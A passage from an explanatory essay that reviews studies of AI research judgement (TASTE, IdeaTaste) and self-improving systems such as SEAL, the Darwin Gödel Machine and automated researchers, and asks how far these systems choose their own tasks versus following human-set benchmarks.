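The human figure also needs care, because the same researcher had not always scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues instead drew a score for each proposal from other researchers and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, but these are the clearest cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The commenter also thought the models had too few resources, since they wrote little before answering and could not search the web.

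The models' weakness at comparing proposals may be partly specific to pairs that address the same research question. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs that addressed different questions. On same-question pairs, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal answered the question.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents can anticipate what human researchers will choose to work on next. An agent whose proposal doesn't match any human paper might still have found a good direction that people missed. To check this, the researchers asked experts to compare unmatched AI proposals with unmatched human papers, without telling them which were which. The experts thought the AI proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed.

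These results are compatible with the automated researchers' success. An agent with mediocre judgement can still find a good method if it can test many quickly, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing games in which its moves were almost random at first. Where a test takes months, or nobody knows what to measure, the agent has to choose well the first time. The human-built benchmark therefore reduced the automated researchers' need for good judgement.

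### Who chooses the aim

In each of the four systems, an AI did a job that was a human's according to the 2019 complaint, but people still decided what counted as success.

| System | What the AI built | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training text and settings | Passages and puzzles, with answers for training |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools and working methods | Coding tests and the rules of the search |
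| Hyperagents | Reward functions and a way of making improvements | Descriptions of the tasks and measures of success |
| Automated researchers | Training methods and data | Ten failures to fix, benchmarks and rules |

These systems refute the human-source claim if it means that a person must prepare the training data or write the reward function for each new task. A weaker version survives, because people built or chose the test that guided each system, and many of those tests are themselves datasets. Building a good test can be hard, as the failure to generalise from one benchmark suggests. But one test can guide hundreds of attempts, and sometimes a simple one is enough, as with the robot, which needed only a sentence and a measurement of height.

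AI systems may also take over some of this work. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions about a passage while it still has access to the text. Chen and colleagues want a program that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a full test. Both ideas would bring back the main weakness of self-training.

Yang (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, seeks to overcome three limits that human creators place on AI. Models learn inefficiently from small, specialised collections of text, their training depends on a finite supply of human writing, and their training methods are limited to those that human researchers have managed to discover and explore. Yang addresses these limits by having models expand small collections into richer training text, generate extra text for their own pretraining, and search through more learning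 algorithms than people could try by hand. SEAL addresses the first limit, while the automated researchers and the learning rule that Oh and colleagues' system discovered address the third. None of the three limits concerns who chooses the task, so a system could overcome them all and still work only on what people asked for.

The self-direction claim, that a standard model does not choose which new tasks to learn, therefore holds up better than the human-source claim. These systems do, however, choose how to pursue their aims. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But every run began with a briefing that named the failure to fix. An agent deciding for itself whether deception or privacy was the more important problem would have no benchmark to consult, and would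 need a kind of judgement that models have so far shown little of in TASTE.
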